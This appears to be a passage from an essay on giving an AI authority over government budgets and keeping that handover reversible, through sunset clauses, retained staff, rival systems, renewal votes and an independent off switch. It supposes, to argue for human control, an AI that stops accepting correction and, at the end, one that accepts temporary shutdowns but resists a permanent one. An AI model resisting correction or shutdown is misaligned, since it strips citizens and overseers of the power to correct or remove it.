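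- It might conclude for itself that it governs better when people trust it, and that they trust a ruler they can remove. But it might stop accepting correction if it changed its mind about this.

It also matters whose corrections the AI accepts. If it obeys whoever has the password, it will obey a coup leader who steals it. If it obeys only the lawful parliament, it has to decide which group is the lawful parliament when two claim to be.

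Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, told Prime Minister Andy Burnham in a letter on 29 November 2026 that there are "no known methods" of ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. Faisal (2026) reports this in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*.

The next day, Burnham called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" with four parts:

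- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

Burnham was mainly worried about AI that builds its own successors, not AI that governs. But his principle would clearly forbid giving an AI control over its own role. It is less clear whether the principle would forbid giving an AI the final say over a budget. A parliament that could repeal the arrangement might claim that humans were still in control, even if it no longer employed anyone who could write a budget. The compact would be more useful here if it required governments to keep enough trained people to take over.

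Kulveit and colleagues warn that a country that limits AI on its own may fall behind countries that don't, and then come under pressure to give up its limits. That is a good reason to seek an international agreement, but so far one has only been proposed.

### Tying one's own hands

Sometimes people have good reason to make a decision hard to reverse. The philosopher Jon Elster gives the example of Ulysses in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose singing lured sailors to their deaths. He knew he would be tempted, so he had his crew block their ears, tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begged them to let him go.

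Voters might want a handover to be hard to take back. Suppose every government spends too much on pensions just before an election, and voters give an AI the power to set pension spending to stop this. That wouldn't help if ministers could dismiss the AI a month before the vote. Similarly, governments make central banks independent because ministers are tempted to cut interest rates when they want votes.

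But Ulysses was tied up for only a short time, against a danger he knew about, and his crew could untie him afterwards. Voters who gave an AI permanent power would bind people facing dangers that nobody had foreseen. Elster later became more doubtful about comparing constitutions to Ulysses, noting in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that people who write constitutions often try to bind others rather than themselves.

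So the argument supports making a handover slow to reverse, but not permanent. Sweden's parliament can change the constitution only by voting for the same text twice, with an election in between. A similar rule for dismissing the AI would stop ministers from doing it to win the next election, while still letting a determined public get rid of it. Since an AI could also go badly wrong overnight, a court or parliament would need a separate power to suspend it at once for a few months. (Burnham's "always" would bind later voters too, but like an unamendable clause that protects elections, it would do so to keep their other choices open.)

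### Safeguards

A country could use several safeguards to keep a handover reversible, but none would be enough to pass all three tests.

| Safeguard | Law | Capacity | Wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause: the AI's role ends on a set date unless parliament renews it | Strong | No help | Some help, because parliament has to debate it |
| Retained staff who can do the work without the AI | No help | Strong, if they practise | Some help, because voters can compare their work with the AI's |
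| Rival AI systems | No help | Can replace a supplier, but not AI itself | Some help, because one system may expose another's mistakes |
| Renewal votes by the public | Strong, if binding | No help | Strong, if voters have independent information |

Under a sunset clause, supporters of the AI have to win a vote to keep it, whereas normally its opponents would have to win one to remove it. But parliament will renew the AI's role if there is no alternative. After five years, the invented ministry had 590 trained officials and needed 600 to write a budget by itself. With a five-year sunset clause, the vote would therefore come just as the ministry lost that ability.

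Retaining staff would solve that problem fairly cheaply. If 600 officials cost £80,000 each, the bill would be £48 million a year, or about 0.005% of a £1 trillion budget. The difficulty is political, because in a good year the officials would seem to be paid for doing nothing, and a minister who needed savings would be tempted to cut them. They would also need real practice, so they might write the actual budget one year in five, even if the AI would have done it a little better.

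Rival systems would help most against a supplier that raised its prices or neglected its product. A second AI could replace the first, and parliament or the opposition could use a rival system to look for faults in the official budget. But the country would still depend on AI, and systems from different suppliers may share blind spots.

Renewal votes would regularly let people decide whether to take the authority back. Voters could judge better if the vote came soon after a year in which officials had written the budget, because they could compare that budget with the AI's work. If officials never wrote one, voters might reject the AI and find that nobody could replace it.

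The best arrangement would probably combine a sunset clause, renewal votes, retained staff and a rival system to check the figures. The country would have to set this up at the start, because after fifteen years without hiring, the ministry would have only about 206 trained officials, and the people who profited from the AI would have had all that time to gain influence.

All these safeguards assume that the AI, and whoever controls it, would accept losing a vote. Rome's six-month limit worked until a dictator had an army that would help him ignore it. To reduce this risk, a body independent of both the supplier and the cabinet could control the off switch and use it every time officials took over the budget. These shutdowns would test whether people could turn the AI off, at a time when little was at stake. But they would be weaker evidence about a very capable system, which might accept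 a year-long shutdown and resist one meant to be permanent.
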